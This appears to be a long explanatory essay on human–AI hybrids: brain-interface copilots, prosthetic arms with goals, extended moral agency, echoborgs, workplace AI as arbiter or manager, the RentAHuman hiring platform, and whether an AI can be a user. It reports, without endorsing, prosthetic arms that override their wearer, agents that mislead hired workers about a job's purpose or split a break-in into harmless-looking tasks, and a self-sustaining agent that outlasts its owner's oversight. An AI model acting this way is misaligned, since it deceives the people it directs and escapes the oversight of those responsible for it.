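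These figures measure how well the person and copilot did together, which would matter most to a patient deciding whether to use the device, but not how much of the result came from the person. The arm task gives better evidence of the person's contribution because the man had to move randomly chosen blocks to randomly chosen places. A camera could show the software where the blocks were, but the information about which one to move had to come from him. The most direct check would be to replace his signals with noise, or with signals from another attempt, and count how often the arm still moved the right block. The swapped recordings in the monkey experiment with three cubes served this purpose.

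The study was also small, and only one participant had the kind of disability the device is meant to help with. It shows that a copilot can make an impossible task possible for one person. Larger trials are needed to measure how large the benefit would be for most patients, or after months of use at home.

### The sense of agency

Psychologists measure the sense of agency mainly by asking participants to rate how much control they felt or to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People tend to judge this interval to be shorter when they acted voluntarily.

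Berberian and colleagues used both measures in 2012 with people supervising a simulated aircraft. The participants' sense of agency declined as automation took over more of the task. By contrast, Wen, Yamashita and Asama found in 2015 that computer assistance could increase the sense of agency. Their participants steered a dot towards a destination, and in one condition the computer ignored commands that would have taken the dot the wrong way. The participants performed better and felt more in control in that condition, even though many of their commands had no effect. In 2021 Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada varied the level of automation in finer steps during a continuous task. The sense of agency rose with automation up to a level of about 90%, then fell.

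One plausible explanation is that the participants with the dot kept their goal throughout and saw themselves getting closer to it, while those with the aircraft increasingly watched the automation decide what to do. This is not certain, because the tasks also differed in other ways. If it is right, a large α can feel like more control as long as the software has guessed the goal correctly. Designers who set α by asking users how much in control they feel could then give the machine nearly all the control.

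Research on split-brain patients suggests how people might come to accept movements they did not command. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains. *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which a patient's left hemisphere, which controls speech, saw a picture of a chicken claw while the right saw snow. The left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, chose a picture of a shovel. When asked why, the patient, whose speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow, said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Pilarski and colleagues suggest that the same habit of explanation might let amputees experience a prosthesis's unrequested movements as their own. That could make the limb more comfortable to live with, but it would also make their accounts of what they had chosen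 less reliable.

### A prosthesis with goals of its own

Pilarski and colleagues propose that a prosthetic arm should itself be an agent and that its wearer should treat it as one, whereas much of the work on artificial limbs aims to make them as unobtrusive as natural ones. An advanced arm can move in more than twenty independent ways, but the muscles that remain after an amputation supply far fewer clear signals, so someone with a conventional arm often has to control one joint at a time and switch between them. They argue that an arm acting as a capable assistant could fill in what the signals leave out, much as an executive's assistant prepares the papers for a meeting without being asked.

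They call the wearer the director and the arm the assistant. An assistant may be a fixed mechanism, adapt with experience, or have a goal. Either may also treat the other as something that adapts and has goals. The simplest goal for an arm would be the wearer's approval, which reaches the software as a reward signal. The arm might also have other goals, such as not overheating its motors, which the wearer could override.

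Communicative capital is the stock of signals and expectations that a wearer and the software in a prosthetic arm build up by working together. At first, the wearer can only signal approval or disapproval. The software learns from this feedback which facial expressions and tones of voice usually accompany approval. The wearer can then use those cues to teach the arm simple commands, and later combine the commands into shorthand. Building this stock takes time and effort, but afterwards a small signal can convey a lot.

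Some experiments support parts of the proposal. Edwards and colleagues tested an arm that learned to predict which joint its user would want next and offered that joint first. Users finished tasks faster and switched joints by hand less often. When a later version switched automatically, users began to anticipate the switches and often started to move the next joint before the cue sounded. Parker and colleagues tested communication from the arm to the person. They blindfolded people, blocked out sound and had them move an extra robotic arm as close as possible to the walls of a workspace without touching them. The arm gave no feedback, a signal on contact, or a signal based on its learned predictions of a collision. With the predictive signal, the motors wasted much less current in collisions and people crossed the workspace more often.

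This is better evidence for arms that learn than for arms that have goals. Parker's arm predicted collisions, but the person steered it. Mathewson and Pilarski trained an arm through human approval and found a possible gain in performance, but giving feedback while steering seemed to demand more thought from the user. The claim that a goal always raises the best performance a pair could achieve is so far an assumption of the theory. Pilarski and colleagues say they do not know how to measure agency, or whether it comes in degrees or in separate blocks.

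To test the idea, they recommend changing the agency of the arm and of the wearer in controlled steps and measuring the effect on standard tests of hand function. One option is to restrict what the wearer can sense or do, as Parker did, to reveal the arm's contribution. Another is a "Wizard of Oz" trial, in which a hidden person plays the part of an arm far more capable than anyone can yet build. The most important comparison would be between two arms that make equally good predictions, one that follows a fixed rule for using them and one that pursues the wearer's approval. If the second did no better after several weeks, there would be little reason to give arms goals. Researchers could also test communicative capital by having two experienced wearers exchange their trained arms. If the capital is specific to each pair, both new pairs should perform worse, even though both people and both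 arms are skilled.

Pilarski and colleagues compare the arm to a guide dog, which has to disobey when an order would lead its owner into danger. An arm that refused to close around a hot pan might likewise be welcome, but its wearer could no longer count on it to obey her. This aim also fits poorly with Clark's idea of incorporation. In his account, a tool becomes part of someone when she can act through it without thinking about it. Pilarski's wearer does better by keeping in mind that the arm is learning and has goals, though perhaps she needs to do so only during training.

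### Does the aid become part of the moral agent?

The same question arises for devices that help someone decide what is right. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, require that a moral agent can choose freely, can deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on the result. An AI aid could supply or damage any of the three, depending on the device. Their six main cases are hypothetical, though existing technology makes many of the devices possible.

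| Condition | A device that supplies it | A device that damages it |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Mari cannot control her impulses until she wears a shirt that helps her to do so | Reko lets an app plan his days until it is making his decisions |
| Moral deliberation | Riku cannot read emotions, and a smart helmet lets him know when he has upset someone | Jari's memory aid gives him false memories, and he reasons from them |
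| Motivation | Lisa is too depressed to do what she knows is right, and a device lifts her mood when she needs to act | Sari leaves moral decisions to a device and loses her own motivation |

Telakivi and colleagues notice that we judge the two columns differently. We readily say that Mari and her shirt together form a moral agent, which Mari alone was not, at least when it came to her impulses. But we see Reko as an agent whom the app is holding back. They defend this difference by distinguishing parts of a thinking process from parts of an agent. Both devices are part of someone's thinking process, but only the shirt contributes to the abilities that make Mari a moral agent, so only the shirt is part of the agent.

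That is a reasonable way to describe cases whose outcome we know. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to buy the device, because Reko's app also worked well at first. A device might also give a person free choice one day and take it away a few days later, and it would be odd to say that the agent had shrunk in between. Telakivi and colleagues accept that such judgements must be made case by case. Their practical concern is that people should be able to stop using these devices, and Reko might find it hard to go back to making his own plans after a year without practice.

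Tomczyk accepts that a person's thinking can extend into a device but denies that the person can. In her view, an autonomous agent must be conscious, understand what her own thoughts are about and experience herself as the source of her actions. Only the human part of the system meets these requirements. She draws on a later argument by Chalmers, who co-wrote the Otto example. He argues that consciousness requires information that is directly available for controlling behaviour, and Otto has to read his notebook before he can use what is in it. Otto's beliefs may therefore extend into the notebook, but his consciousness does not.

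Tomczyk also imagines that Otto commits a crime and remembers it only because he wrote it down. If the agent were Otto plus his notebook, we would have to punish the pair, which seems absurd. Tomczyk acknowledges that such puzzles only give us a motive to look for a better argument. They are also weaker than they seem, because we punish a whole person without asking which part of his brain planned the crime.

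Farina and Lavazza defend the opposite view with the example of a necklace that makes an annoying noise when its wearer drinks alcohol. If the necklace breaks and he gets drunk, they think it would be unfair to judge him as if he had never relied on it. Tomczyk agrees that losing a deeply integrated device changes what someone can do and how we should treat him, but she thinks this is a fact about him and that the necklace made no decision.

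The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest, since both could say that Mari can control herself with the shirt but not without it, and that this affects what we may expect of her. They disagree about whether the shirt is part of the one who acts or something she needs in order to act. This could matter if someone destroyed the shirt on purpose. On the extended view, that might count as an assault on Mari, while on the other view it might count as damage to her property, however serious the consequences. For most other purposes, it matters more whether Mari can understand, correct and remove the shirt. Telakivi and colleagues cite Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, who similarly say that worries about manipulation, privacy and responsibility remain however we classify the device.

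Tomczyk describes an autonomous agent as someone who is aware of being the source of her actions and feels in control of them. The experiments on the sense of agency make this description harder to apply. When the computer ignored participants' wrong commands, they felt more in control than those who steered alone, and this feeling misled them about how much they had contributed. Consciousness may still be necessary for agency, as Tomczyk argues, but feeling in control is weak evidence of agency.

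Her argument also applies only to devices without intentions of their own. If an artificial system ever had the features she requires, she would treat the person and the system as a group with more than one subject. An arm built to gain its wearer's approval has a goal in the engineer's sense, but nothing suggests that it experiences anything. So by her standard, the wearer would still be the only autonomous agent.

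Clark's position allows this view, since he holds that human thinking is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes this and challenges it by asking whether a machine could be at the centre instead, with people as its extensions.

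## People who act for an AI

Psychologists had people speak other people's words long before anyone tried it with a machine. In the late 1970s, Stanley Milgram gave volunteers a hidden earpiece and had them repeat aloud what a second person said. He called such a pair a cyranoid, after the poet in Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac* who gives a handsome but inarticulate soldier the words to court Roxane. *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) describes some of his pilot studies. In one, teachers interviewed children aged 11 and 12 without knowing that Milgram was supplying the answers, and all the teachers seemed to take the interviews at face value. Others tested whether listeners would notice if the person supplying the words changed mid-conversation.

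The speaker's part is easier than it sounds. *The Body That Speaks* (Gillespie and Corti, 2016) reports that a practised speaker repeats the words about 250 milliseconds after hearing them, roughly the length of a syllable. She can still shake her head as she hears herself say "no". Listeners assume that whoever utters the words also composed them, a mistake Milgram called the cyranic illusion. His pilot studies show that this can happen, but they give little evidence of how often it would.

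Gillespie and Corti classify these hybrids by the body that speaks (mechanical, virtual or human) and by the source of the words (human or artificial). One combination is a person who talks through a remote-controlled robot. An echoborg is the reverse, a computer program that talks through a person.

### Speaking a chatbot's words

Corti and Gillespie ran three experiments with echoborgs at the London School of Economics. A researcher in another room passed what the participant said to a chatbot and read its replies into a microphone. A graduate student with an earpiece repeated them to the participant. Other participants read the replies on a screen. Each conversation lasted ten minutes. The main chatbot was Cleverbot, which draws its replies from past conversations with people on the internet, so it has no consistent identity. To keep the trials alike, the researchers fixed its answers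 about its name (Kim), what it studied (psychology) and where it came from (London).

In one experiment, a Turing test, 41 interrogators typed messages to a chatbot and a human volunteer, then had to say which was the human. Of these, 21 read the replies as text. The other 20 faced two students, who each spoke the replies from one source, and knew that neither student would add anything of her own. All 21 readers and 18 of the 20 listeners identified the human, so having a human speaker did not significantly improve the chatbot's chance of passing. A human speaker did raise the chatbot's average rating for human-likeness, from about 2 to about 4 on a scale from 1 to 10. The human volunteers scored above 8 in both conditions.

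In a second experiment, researchers told 58 people that the partner they were talking to could be either passing on a chatbot's words or only pretending to be a chatbot. The words always came from Cleverbot. Of the 30 people who read the replies, 11 thought a human was pretending, compared with 22 of the 28 who met the speaker in person.

The remaining experiment, with 41 participants and three different chatbots, was closest to ordinary life, because the researchers did not mention computers and said the partner was another volunteer. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 readers said they felt they had been talking to a computer, compared with only 3 of the 20 people who had met the speaker.

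The listeners still noticed that the chatbot's replies were odd, but they mostly attributed them to the woman in front of them. Fifteen of those 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script. Some guessed that the study was about people who break social norms, and others that it was about talking to someone who was shy, had autism or had a speech impairment. The listeners also felt less comfortable than the readers, at 3.4 against 5.5 on the ten-point scale.

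The samples were small. The listeners may also have been more suspicious than they would be elsewhere, because people in a laboratory tend to expect tricks and the replies took about four to six seconds to arrive. The chatbots were poor at conversation by today's standards. A current language model would give listeners fewer reasons for doubt, so these results probably understate how easily someone could pass off its words as her own.

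The researchers set the goal, the chatbot chose the words and the student spoke them. An echoborg is therefore a person–AI–person configuration, and both the chatbot and the student are prostheses of the researchers.

### Reverse centaurs and minotaurs

The students knew what they had agreed to and could go home afterwards. Doctorow (2025), in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, writes about people who depend on such work for their income. He argues that people who are delighted with AI at work are centaurs, who decide when and how to use the machine, while those who find it miserable are reverse centaurs, who serve as the machine's assistants.

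Doctorow's main example is a summer reading guide, published by Hearst in 2025, that recommended books a chatbot had invented. The journalist Jason Koebler found that the freelance writer named on the list had produced almost all of a 64-page supplement. As an intern, Koebler had compiled similar lists in a team of three, with an experienced journalist overseeing them and a fact-checking department supporting them. Doctorow argues that one writer could not have done all this work without AI, and that the writer's real job was to take the blame for the AI's mistakes. He calls this role an "accountability sink", a phrase he borrows from Dan Davies.

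Doctorow, also a freelance writer, uses AI too. He once wanted to quote a podcast but could not remember which one, so he had a program on his laptop transcribe about 30 hours of audio. He then searched the text and checked the quotation against the recording. He chose the tool and could have stopped using it at any time. He draws the same contrast between a cyclist who rides to work by choice and a delivery rider with an impossible quota.

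The example supports Doctorow's point about workload better than his definition of a reverse centaur. He concedes that nobody knows whether the writer's boss told him to use AI. If the writer chose to use it, he had the choice that Doctorow associates with centaurs, but no good alternative. The publisher decided how much one man should deliver, and the AI wrote text when asked, without setting the task or the pace. Saying that the machine used the writer therefore leaves out the publisher, which used both. Doctorow would probably accept this, since he thinks the important questions are who a technology is for and who it is done to.

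The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke argue in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023) that AI is more likely to direct soldiers than to be directed by them. Many military writers had expected the reverse. Sparrow and Henschke call these AI-led teams minotaurs, using the other animal from Grey Walter's 1969 lecture. Planning and analysis are becoming easier to automate, while moving through a ruined building is still hard for a robot. If that continues, it would make sense for machines to do more of the thinking and people more of the physical work. Rapid progress in robotics would weaken the forecast.

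Doctorow objects to who benefits, while Sparrow and Henschke predict which tasks people will be left with. A minotaur team could therefore be good for the people in it, and that is also the best reply to the view that direction by a machine is degrading in itself. Direction by a machine can be safer. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system orders a climb, pilots are supposed to follow it even if an air traffic controller tells them to descend, because the system reacts to the other aircraft faster than the controller can. It can also be fairer, if a scheduling program gives everyone the worst shifts in turn and a human manager would have spared his friends. People also choose it freely, as drivers do when they let a navigation program pick the turns.

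These are good reasons to reject a blanket objection, but each depends on a condition. The pilots have trained with the system and know what it is for, the shift workers would need to see the rule to know it was fair, and the driver can ignore the next instruction to turn. The freelance writer had none of these protections. He would have been no better off with a human editor who set the same workload, which suggests that the workload and his inability to change it harmed him more than the AI's involvement did.

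### Answering for a system and taking orders from it

*From Tool to Agent*, the study of workplace AI mentioned earlier, is based on interviews with 16 workers in the United States: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each spoke for about an hour and a half at their workplace and demonstrated the system they used. The study calls the system an assistant in healthcare, where doctors still made the decisions, an arbiter in finance, where it made a decision that the worker had to explain to someone else, and a manager in the cases where workers took direction from it.

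The arbiter cases involved bankers and loan officers whose system approved or refused loans. Customers asked why they had been turned down, and one banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". A loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances, one of whom got a loan while the other did not. He could only say he was sorry. Two branch managers recalled refusals involving bankruptcies that followed medical problems or natural disasters. They thought these decisions missed something important, but the system gave them little opportunity to add this information.

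These bankers are in much the same position as the student who voiced Cleverbot. Customers put their questions to a banker, but the answers come from a system whose workings she cannot see. The worker still has to answer for an outcome after the power to decide it has moved to the system, which the study calls "accountability-authority asymmetry". Writers on automation call a person who absorbs blame in this way a "moral crumple zone".

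In the manager cases, people had to explain themselves only when they departed from the system. At one chain, someone came in once a week to check whether the crew were following the scheduling program. A crew member said that they complied for a while after each visit and then went back to doing as they liked. He wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar, and whether the program was rewarding speed. An explanation of one day's schedule would not have answered his question, which was about a pattern over many weeks. He also missed talking to managers and other workers. A recruiting director, whose system only made recommendations, said that people now had to defend choosing something else.

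A supply chain analyst, making the managers' case for obedience, said that when some workers ignore the system, they spoil the plan for everyone whose work depends on theirs. This is a serious argument in a warehouse or a kitchen, where one person who departs from the plan can leave someone else idle. It is a reason for workers to follow the system at the time, but it does not justify keeping the rules secret or denying workers a way to challenge them later.

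Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Each role also coincided almost entirely with one line of work, so the bankers' frustrations might come from lending rather than from having an AI as arbiter. The researchers did not interview the customers or the people who bought the systems. The study's definition of AI included programs that follow fixed rules, so a worker can be in this position without a very advanced machine.

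### How an agent hires a person

In these workplaces, a company stands between the worker and the system. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, appears to remove the company. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder, Patricia Tani, launched it in early February 2026.

People who want work list their skills, location and hourly rate in a profile. An agent connects to the site through an ordinary programming interface or through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that gives language models access to outside tools. It can search the profiles and book someone directly, or advertise a job at a fixed price and wait for people to apply. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* (2026) reports that the agent sends instructions straight to the worker, and that most advertised rates were between $25 and $70 an hour. Workers are paid once their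 proof is approved, as in Ana's errand. In the early weeks, payment was typically in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value.

Some of the first jobs resembled publicity stunts more than errands. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, one agent offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying an AI had paid them to hold it. Another listing offered $5 for photographs of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing". The Decoder described the platform as probably a gimmick.

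Liteplo claimed that 10,000 users registered within 48 hours. Soon afterwards, The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* reported the site's claim of more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active agents, or about a thousand workers per agent. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded every public listing on 20 February. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places for workers, since one listing can ask for hundreds of people.

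| Time in 2026 | People registered | Signs of agents | Jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 81,000 | About 80 active agents | No count | The News International |
| Mid to late February | 539,000 | 28 accounts that posted through software | 303 listings, 37 of them marked "completed" | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| 31 May | No count | 19 names with an agent or bot label | 778 genuine task listings | YeckehZaare |
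| Later | 787,000 | No count | No count | RentAHuman |

The registration figures come from the platform itself. Creating a profile takes only a few minutes, so these figures show how many people were curious or hoped for work. The figures for agents each measure something different, so they cannot show a trend, but all of them are far smaller than the number of profiles.

Finished work is the hardest to count because clients can close a listing without hiring anyone. Of the 37 listings marked "completed" in February, 35 had not filled any places. Mehta and Deshkumar's breakdown of filled places adds up to 295, about 2.4% of those on offer, although one sentence of their paper describes the 295 as listings. People had sent in almost 51,000 applications, more than 170 for every filled place. Some listings were still open, so the final ratio may have been lower.

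By the end of May, 531 of the 981 records that YeckehZaare collected had been cancelled. A client might have cancelled after finding someone elsewhere, so a cancelled listing is not necessarily a failed job. YeckehZaare also found two rival sites nearly empty, and they were still nearly empty in August.

Reports from workers are mixed. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter who had done odd jobs before describes earning nothing. One of the two researchers behind the February count applied for a small job, followed an Instagram page as the listing asked, and sent a screenshot as proof. The client never accepted the application or paid. Qazinform reproduces a post by a worker who announced a payment within days of the launch. Some people were evidently paid, but none of these sources gives the number.

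### Who was the client?

In February, people using the website in a browser apparently posted about two thirds of the 303 listings, and the other 99 came through software connections. We can't tell from these shares exactly how many listings came from agents, because a person can write a script that posts through the programming interface, and an agent can operate a browser. The site's own labels don't help, because the site labeled 300 of the 303 clients as human, including every client that had posted through software.

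By May the labels had become more varied, and roughly a tenth of the genuine listings were labelled as coming from agents or bots. The February figure of a third was based on how a listing arrived, and the May figure on what its owner or the platform called the client, so the difference does not show that agents' share fell. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, says that other researchers should repeat the February measurements on other platforms and at other times before anyone generalises from them.

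Almost every job probably had a human client, because an agent needs an account and money, and somebody has to provide both. Qazinform noted that in many cases people still seemed to be setting up or testing the tasks. It is less clear how many of those people knew what their agent had asked for. Mehta and Deshkumar found an account named "Cursor Agent", apparently a programming assistant, that was advertising pieces of a larger job. Its owner might have approved each advertisement or might never have seen them, and the researchers could not rule out that a person was operating the account. If the owner had asked only for a working program, the goal was still the owner's, and hiring someone was the agent's way of reaching it. Whether an agent could ever be the true employer is a separate question, and JURIST points out that no legal system currently recognises an agent as a person.

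The platform has meanwhile become more ordinary. Its front page now offers to plan a street-sign campaign, compare designs or test an app. A human client who hires someone there directly gets much the same service as on any other marketplace for odd jobs.

### How a human prosthesis differs from an artificial one

A courier and a delivery robot can fill the same role for an AI, but the courier understands what she is doing, can refuse to do it, can be deceived about it, and has interests that the task may harm.

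A person who understands the task is more useful, because the client can leave things out of the instructions. Ben, the courier who fetched the wrong parcel for Ana, could have compared the name on the label with hers even though the instructions mentioned only a number. A robot with a language model might also catch such a mistake, so this difference between people and robots is shrinking. But if Ben saw the wrong name and took the parcel anyway, we can still blame him, whereas a robot that did the same would have a fault for someone to repair.

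A worker's ability to refuse inconveniences the client and sometimes protects everyone else. An engineer can build a robotic arm that will not grip a hot pan, but has to decide in advance what it will reject, whereas a person can object to something nobody foresaw, as the crew at the chain did when they drifted away from their schedule. How much this protects others depends on what she would lose by refusing and on who else is available. One listing in February attracted 7,815 applications, so a client turned down by one worker could easily have found another.

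False information can mislead a worker as it can a camera, but it also wrongs the worker. The labels on RentAHuman gave workers no reliable way to tell whether a human or a program was hiring them, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists informed consent to agent clients among the unsolved problems. A lie about the purpose of a job is usually more serious than one about the client. One worker might agree to photograph a side door and another to ask a receptionist when the office closes, neither knowing that the same client wants to break in. The review therefore recommends that platforms check combinations of harmless-looking tasks, which workers cannot do because each sees only one task.

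Even an honest job can harm the worker, who, unlike a robot, has something to lose when a client records where she has been. YeckehZaare and three paid coders examined what listings required of workers, including the proof they had to supply. In about 31% of listings, clients asked for proof of identity, in 24% for the use of a personal account, and in 19% for work or evidence on more than one occasion. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how exposing these demands were, 56% of listings scored 4 or 5. YeckehZaare designed the scale without consulting any workers, so it measures what clients requested and not how much workers minded.

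Listings with an agent or bot label were about as likely as the others to get a high score (58% against 56%). More of them were for tasks in the physical world (75% against 45%). But 30 of the 72 were for research fieldwork, and they came from only 20 names, so a few clients with similar projects could account for the gap. On this evidence, workers' loss of privacy is related more to selling odd jobs to strangers online than to whether the client is a machine.

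### Hands, a face, a signature and a judgement

What the person lends also matters. Someone who carries a parcel up the stairs for a client lends her hands, and the client would be equally happy with a robot that could manage the stairs. Her main interests are fair pay and a safe job, and if she does it well, nobody else has to know who she was.

Someone who speaks for an AI gives it a human face. The echoborg experiments suggest that listeners treat the words as hers and judge her for any awkwardness in them. The person with the $100 sign also gave the AI a human face, since a sign on a post would have attracted less attention. Listeners and passers-by may trust a message more because a human delivers it. If this misleads them, the worker's consent to the job does not count as theirs.

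Someone who signs a document can be found later and held to it, so lending her name may carry a risk that lasts much longer than the job. She needs to know what the document is for before she can sensibly accept that risk. Mehta and Deshkumar classed four of the February listings as requests to stand in for someone else's identity. These listings had a median rate of $60 an hour, the highest of any type of abuse the two researchers identified.

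Lending a judgement means deciding something for the client, such as which of two designs looks better or whether a scan shows a bleed. The radiologists in *From Tool to Agent* did this when they compared the system's findings with their own. Judgement is the only loan that a client can ruin by directing the person too closely. If an agent tells a taster that the soup is good and asks her to confirm it, her answer is of little use, and the same is true if she has to taste two hundred soups in an hour.

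People often mistake one of these for another. A customer at the bank may think the banker is lending her judgement when she is lending only her face. Readers of the Hearst supplement saw a writer's name and reasonably assumed he had chosen the books. He had lent his signature to a list he had no time to judge, and an editor could have found this out by asking him what one of the books was about.

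## Whether an AI can be a user

When an AI agent hires a courier, writes her instructions and checks her photograph, it does much of what an employer does. To say that it is also using her, in the sense in which a person uses a prosthesis, takes an argument:

1. A user is a party whose goal an action serves and who can direct and correct the parts that carry it out.
2. Some AI systems have goals that other parties' actions serve, and can direct and correct those parties.
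3. So some AI systems are users.

The conclusion follows only if "goal" has the same meaning throughout. In a loose sense, many AI systems have goals, but so do many devices that nobody would call users. In a strict sense, the definition covers only the right parties, but perhaps no AI system is among them.

### Four cases for the definition

Suppose a thermostat has a small screen that shows "Open a window" when the room reaches 26°C. The woman who lives there opens one, and if the room stays warm, the message reappears. The thermostat has a goal, directs her and even corrects her, but only in a loose sense. She chose 26°C for her own comfort, and if she turns the dial to 28, the "goal" changes too. The thermostat also has only one thing to try, so if the window is stuck, it will keep showing the same message.

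A navigation app can find many routes to one destination and works out a new one whenever the driver misses a turn, so it directs and corrects her better than the thermostat could. She is still the user, because she chose the destination. If the app sent some drivers the long way round to relieve a crowded bridge, they would be serving a goal they might not share, but that goal would belong to the city or company that wanted the bridge kept clear, not to the app.

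Suppose a charity gives an AI agent $5,000 and six months to map which of a city's drinking fountains work. The agent hires people to photograph the fountains, rejects old pictures and moves money to districts where few people apply. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions for describing agency separately from intelligence, and this agent could score highly on all of them. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it can proceed on reasonable assumptions without asking anyone. Goal persistence is how well it keeps pursuing a goal by changing its strategy when something fails, which the thermostat cannot do. These dimensions describe how a system pursues a goal but do not identify whose goal it is. The charity wanted the map and can still cancel the project, so the charity is the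 user.

The definition is hardest to apply when the owner disappears. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner's death. Suppose the charity closes and the agent keeps selling access to its map to pay for servers and photographers. Its customers want the map but do not direct the photographers, and nobody from the charity can be reached to direct them.

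We could still call the charity the user, just as a trust carries out its founder's wishes after her death, although a trust, unlike this agent, has living trustees who can correct mistakes. We could instead call the agent the user. Nothing inside it changed when the charity closed, but its role could still have changed if it and the charity both had the goal all along. The charity would then have been the user because it could overrule the agent, and its closure would have left the agent in charge. If an AI cannot have a goal, the photographers are now working towards a goal that nobody has.

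### Borrowed goals

The most common reason for denying that an AI system can be a user is that its goals come from its developers and clients. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) finds more agency in systems built on large models than in earlier kinds of AI, but notes that users define the goals at the start. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether existing AI systems can have wellbeing, describes language agents that Park and colleagues built to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a written backstory that sets out its occupation, relationships and goals, so someone could change its goals by rewriting the backstory. The agent observes what happens, reflects on it and plans how to promote those goals.

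*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) replies that every autonomous system begins with goals it did not choose. A programmer sets them for a machine, and "mother nature", metaphorically, sets them for an animal. On this account, a system is an agent if it goes on to develop further goals. A capuchin monkey, for example, starts out wanting food and learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone.

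The reply shows that a goal's origin does not disqualify it, but the monkey example sets a standard that is easy to meet. Cracking things open is a means to food, just as hiring a photographer is a means to a map. If finding a new means were enough, a navigation app would acquire a goal whenever it chose a different bridge. A stricter test is whether the new goal can outlast the purpose it first served, as when someone takes up running to lose weight and later runs for its own sake. An agent that kept hiring photographers after the city had fitted every fountain with a sensor might pass this test, although its owner would reasonably call that a malfunction.

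Employees also serve other people's goals. A woman who buys supplies for a hospital did not set its goals, but she is plainly an agent when she tells a delivery driver which entrance to use. However, she took the job for her own reasons and can resign, whereas nobody gave the fountain agent a choice. The comparison also doesn't show that an AI can be a user, because the supplies are for the hospital. The hospital is therefore the user of the driver, and the buyer acts on its behalf. She is a user in her own right when she orders her own lunch, but the fountain agent has no obvious equivalent of ordering something for itself.

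### The linguistic automaton

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that language models have no goals of their own to begin with. They start from what many definitions of an agent have in common, which is a system that does something by itself according to goals or norms. Three conditions follow, which Barandiaran and colleagues first set out in 2009:

- Individuality: the system produces and sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings.
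- Normativity: what it needs in order to keep going determines what is good or bad for it.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system itself is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, which do not simply push it around.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It makes its own membrane and the chemistry inside it. Sugar is good for it because it would fall apart without nutrients. It also regulates its own movement towards the sugar.

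On Barandiaran and Almendros's analysis, ChatGPT fails the conditions of individuality and normativity. People maintain it, and it is unclear whether "it" refers to the text, the model or the hardware. It was trained with a loss function, a formula that scores errors, which was imposed from outside. Nothing it writes puts its existence at risk. It does somewhat better on interactional asymmetry. A chatbot waits for a prompt, but a model running in an agent's loop can steer itself to some extent. They call such a model a linguistic automaton, a "library-that-talks". Its training texts reflect the purposes of the people who wrote them, so it can produce sentences that look purposeful without having a purpose. The fountain agent's message to a photographer would be an example.

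Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that a model never notices its own mistakes unless someone prompts it to look, but an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and rewrites the code gets that prompt from its tools. They could answer that the standard of success still comes from outside the agent, and better performance alone would not refute that.

An agent that pays for its own servers is a harder case for people who deny that an AI can be a user. If it sells too little it stops running, so income is good for it in roughly the way sugar is good for a bacterium. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca discusses a self-driving car whose software heads for a petrol station when the tank is low, and argues that the software preserves the car and keeps itself working only by doing so. That argument does not work for an agent that spends its income on keeping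 its own program running. A critic can still point out that a bacterium builds its own parts while the agent rents them, and that somebody may have programmed the agent to stay solvent.

The agent does differ from a living thing in these ways, but it is less clear that the differences matter for being a user. A company can hire a courier even though it does not grow a membrane or digest sugar. Barandiaran and Almendros make a good case that language models lack the kind of agency that organisms have, but they would need a further argument to show that using someone requires it.

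They also describe a view on which language models do count as agents. On this view, having a mind consists in drawing the right inferences from representations of the world, so it doesn't matter how the conclusions are carried out. A model that works out that it will rain cannot pick up an umbrella, but it can send you a message telling you to take one, or signal a car to close its sunroof. Here a person and a motor play the same role in carrying out the model's conclusion, as the argument for AI users requires. But even on this view, the most favourable to AI agency, the goal in the example is the person's, because the umbrella keeps you dry and does nothing for the model.

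Miller (2025) takes a middle position in *An Eye for an 'I'*, arguing that an agent must be able to sense and change the world it inhabits, that some AI models are already low-level agents, and that a body could raise their level. If borrowed senses count, hiring photographers gives the fountain agent some of the sensing ability it lacked.

### The octopus's tentacle

Figà-Talamanca's main argument is about how we interpret behaviour. He starts with an influential 2004 account by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, which counts an artificial system as an agent if it is interactive (it affects its surroundings and they affect it), autonomous (it can act without direct outside control) and adaptive (it learns from experience). Software that reroutes a self-driving car around an obstacle without asking the driver seems to qualify.

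About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus fetches food, the tentacle's own nerves determine where it bends. But Figà-Talamanca thinks we should not call the tentacle an agent. If a severed tentacle made the same movement, there would be no mouth to bring the food to, and we might see only purposeless twitching. He thinks the tentacle lacks functional unity, by which he means that one system both generates its goals and pursues them. The whole octopus has functional unity, but in his view neither a tentacle nor the brain has it alone.

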